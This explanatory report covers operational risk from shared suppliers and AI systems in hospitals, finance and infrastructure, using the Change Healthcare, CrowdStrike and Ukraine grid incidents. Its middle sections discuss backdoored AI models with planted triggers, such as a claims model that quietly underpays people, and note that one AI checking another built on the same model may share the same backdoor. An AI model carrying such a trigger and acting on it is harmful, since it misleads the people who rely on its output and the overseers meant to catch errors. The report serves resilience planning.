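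The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare shows how one supplier's failure can affect patients. The company, part of UnitedHealth, handles 15 billion health care transactions a year and touches one in three American patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024). After the attack on 21 February 2024, hospitals had trouble confirming patients' insurance and getting paid, and pharmacies had trouble processing prescriptions. UnitedHealth restored electronic prescribing in about two weeks and planned to start reconnecting its claims network nearly four weeks after the attack.

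The association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in the third week. Of these, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment, and 94% reported financial effects, according to HAP's *Strengthening Cyber Preparedness Following Attack on Change Healthcare*. About 60% said they would need two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change Healthcare was fully working again. This was probably a prediction, since the company had not yet recovered. The attackers also stole data about an estimated 192.7 million people, though HIPAA Journal notes that some people may have been counted twice.

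On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike replaced the update in 78 minutes, but many computers could not start properly to receive the replacement, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of CrowdStrike's software, but that setting did not cover this type of update. A hospital that relies on delaying updates to protect it from a poisoned AI model should check that the delay covers everything its supplier can change.

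### Has a backdoored model ever caused an outage?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced an infrastructure outage to a backdoored AI model. *Outsourced Intelligence* says there is also no publicly confirmed case of a supplier's credit model secretly approving fraudulent loans, or of a claims model misjudging claims because of a planted trigger. It notes that this may be partly because such attacks are hard to detect and prove.

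That warning applies more to bad advice than to outages. A blackout is obvious, and investigators usually spend months looking for its cause, so the lack of any known blackout caused this way is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare or have not happened. A compromised claims model that underpaid a few people each week might never lead to an investigation.

### How severe could a compromise be?

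Financial regulators worry most about many firms failing together. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, urged firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, 2026). The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers add to operational risk. Research published with it found that firms using the same AI technology can face shared risks even if one uses it to score loans and another to manage investments (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

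Engineers who run physical equipment have good reason to expect less damage, because a well-designed plant doesn't depend on its AI system to stay safe. Suppose two safeguards each miss one dangerous command in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss only one in 10,000.

This argument depends on the safeguards being independent. If an operator checks one AI system's commands by reading a summary from another built on the same model, a single backdoor could compromise both systems, and the chance of failure could be as high as one in 100. Separate equipment is much better, but attackers can still reach it. In 2017, malware reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down safely, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake.

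Attackers also have easier ways to cause disruption than poisoning a model, and one who only wants to close a hospital would probably choose ransomware. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the criminals who attacked Change Healthcare got in by using a stolen password on a remote-access system that did not require a second proof of identity. They needed no knowledge of machine learning. According to MIT Technology Review, Kevin Mandia, whose company first raised the alarm about SolarWinds, told Congress that the spies had done more work to stay hidden than they would have needed to destroy things.

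A backdoor suits a patient attacker who wants to act later or avoid suspicion. *Outsourced Intelligence* cites Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that kept access to some American infrastructure for up to five years. A government that patient might find a dormant backdoor useful, especially in a supplier with many customers. But a routine update could remove the backdoor before it was needed.

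The engineers' case is strongest for physical harm, because a pressure limit or a thermostat can stop a dangerous action regardless of why the AI system ordered it. The regulators' case is stronger for loans, insurance claims and payments, because no simple physical limit can stop a wrong credit decision, and the people checking it may rely on the same supplier. For these services, unnoticed errors and precautionary shutdowns seem more likely than a sudden disaster.

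### Which fallbacks have worked?

In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely opening switches at substations. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies' automated controls took much longer to repair. The workers succeeded because the equipment could still be operated by hand and enough people knew how. A more automated network with fewer staff might not recover so quickly.

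Many American hospitals kept going during the Change Healthcare attack by using manual paperwork, but the American Hospital Association says these less efficient processes added substantial administrative costs. Hospitals also lost income while they used them. In *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024), 82% of hospitals reported effects on their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. Even a hospital that had trained its staff well in manual processes could have run short of money before the supplier recovered.

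There is much less evidence about fallbacks designed for AI systems. Radiologists read scans every day, but that doesn't show whether they could handle a full day's scans without AI at the speed the hospital now expects. CISA advises industrial companies to keep manual control available, but its advice isn't evidence that companies have successfully practised using it.

Switching to a second AI provider can help when one firm has a problem, but it may not work when a whole industry needs to switch at once. If 20 firms of equal size all named the same backup provider, and it had spare capacity for five, the other 15 would have to wait. The backup provider might also use the compromised model or cloud service. Firms could ask their backup providers how many other customers have the same plan and which base models the providers use.

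A drill should also cover losing trust in the system's output, which is harder to practise than an outage. Alder Vale could switch off its scanning tool for a morning and tell staff to treat everything it had produced since 03:00 as unreliable. Staff would have to find the original scans, work out which patients had waited too long and decide who needed a second reading. They might find that the only list of those patients was inside the tool, which would be far better to discover in a drill than in a real compromise.
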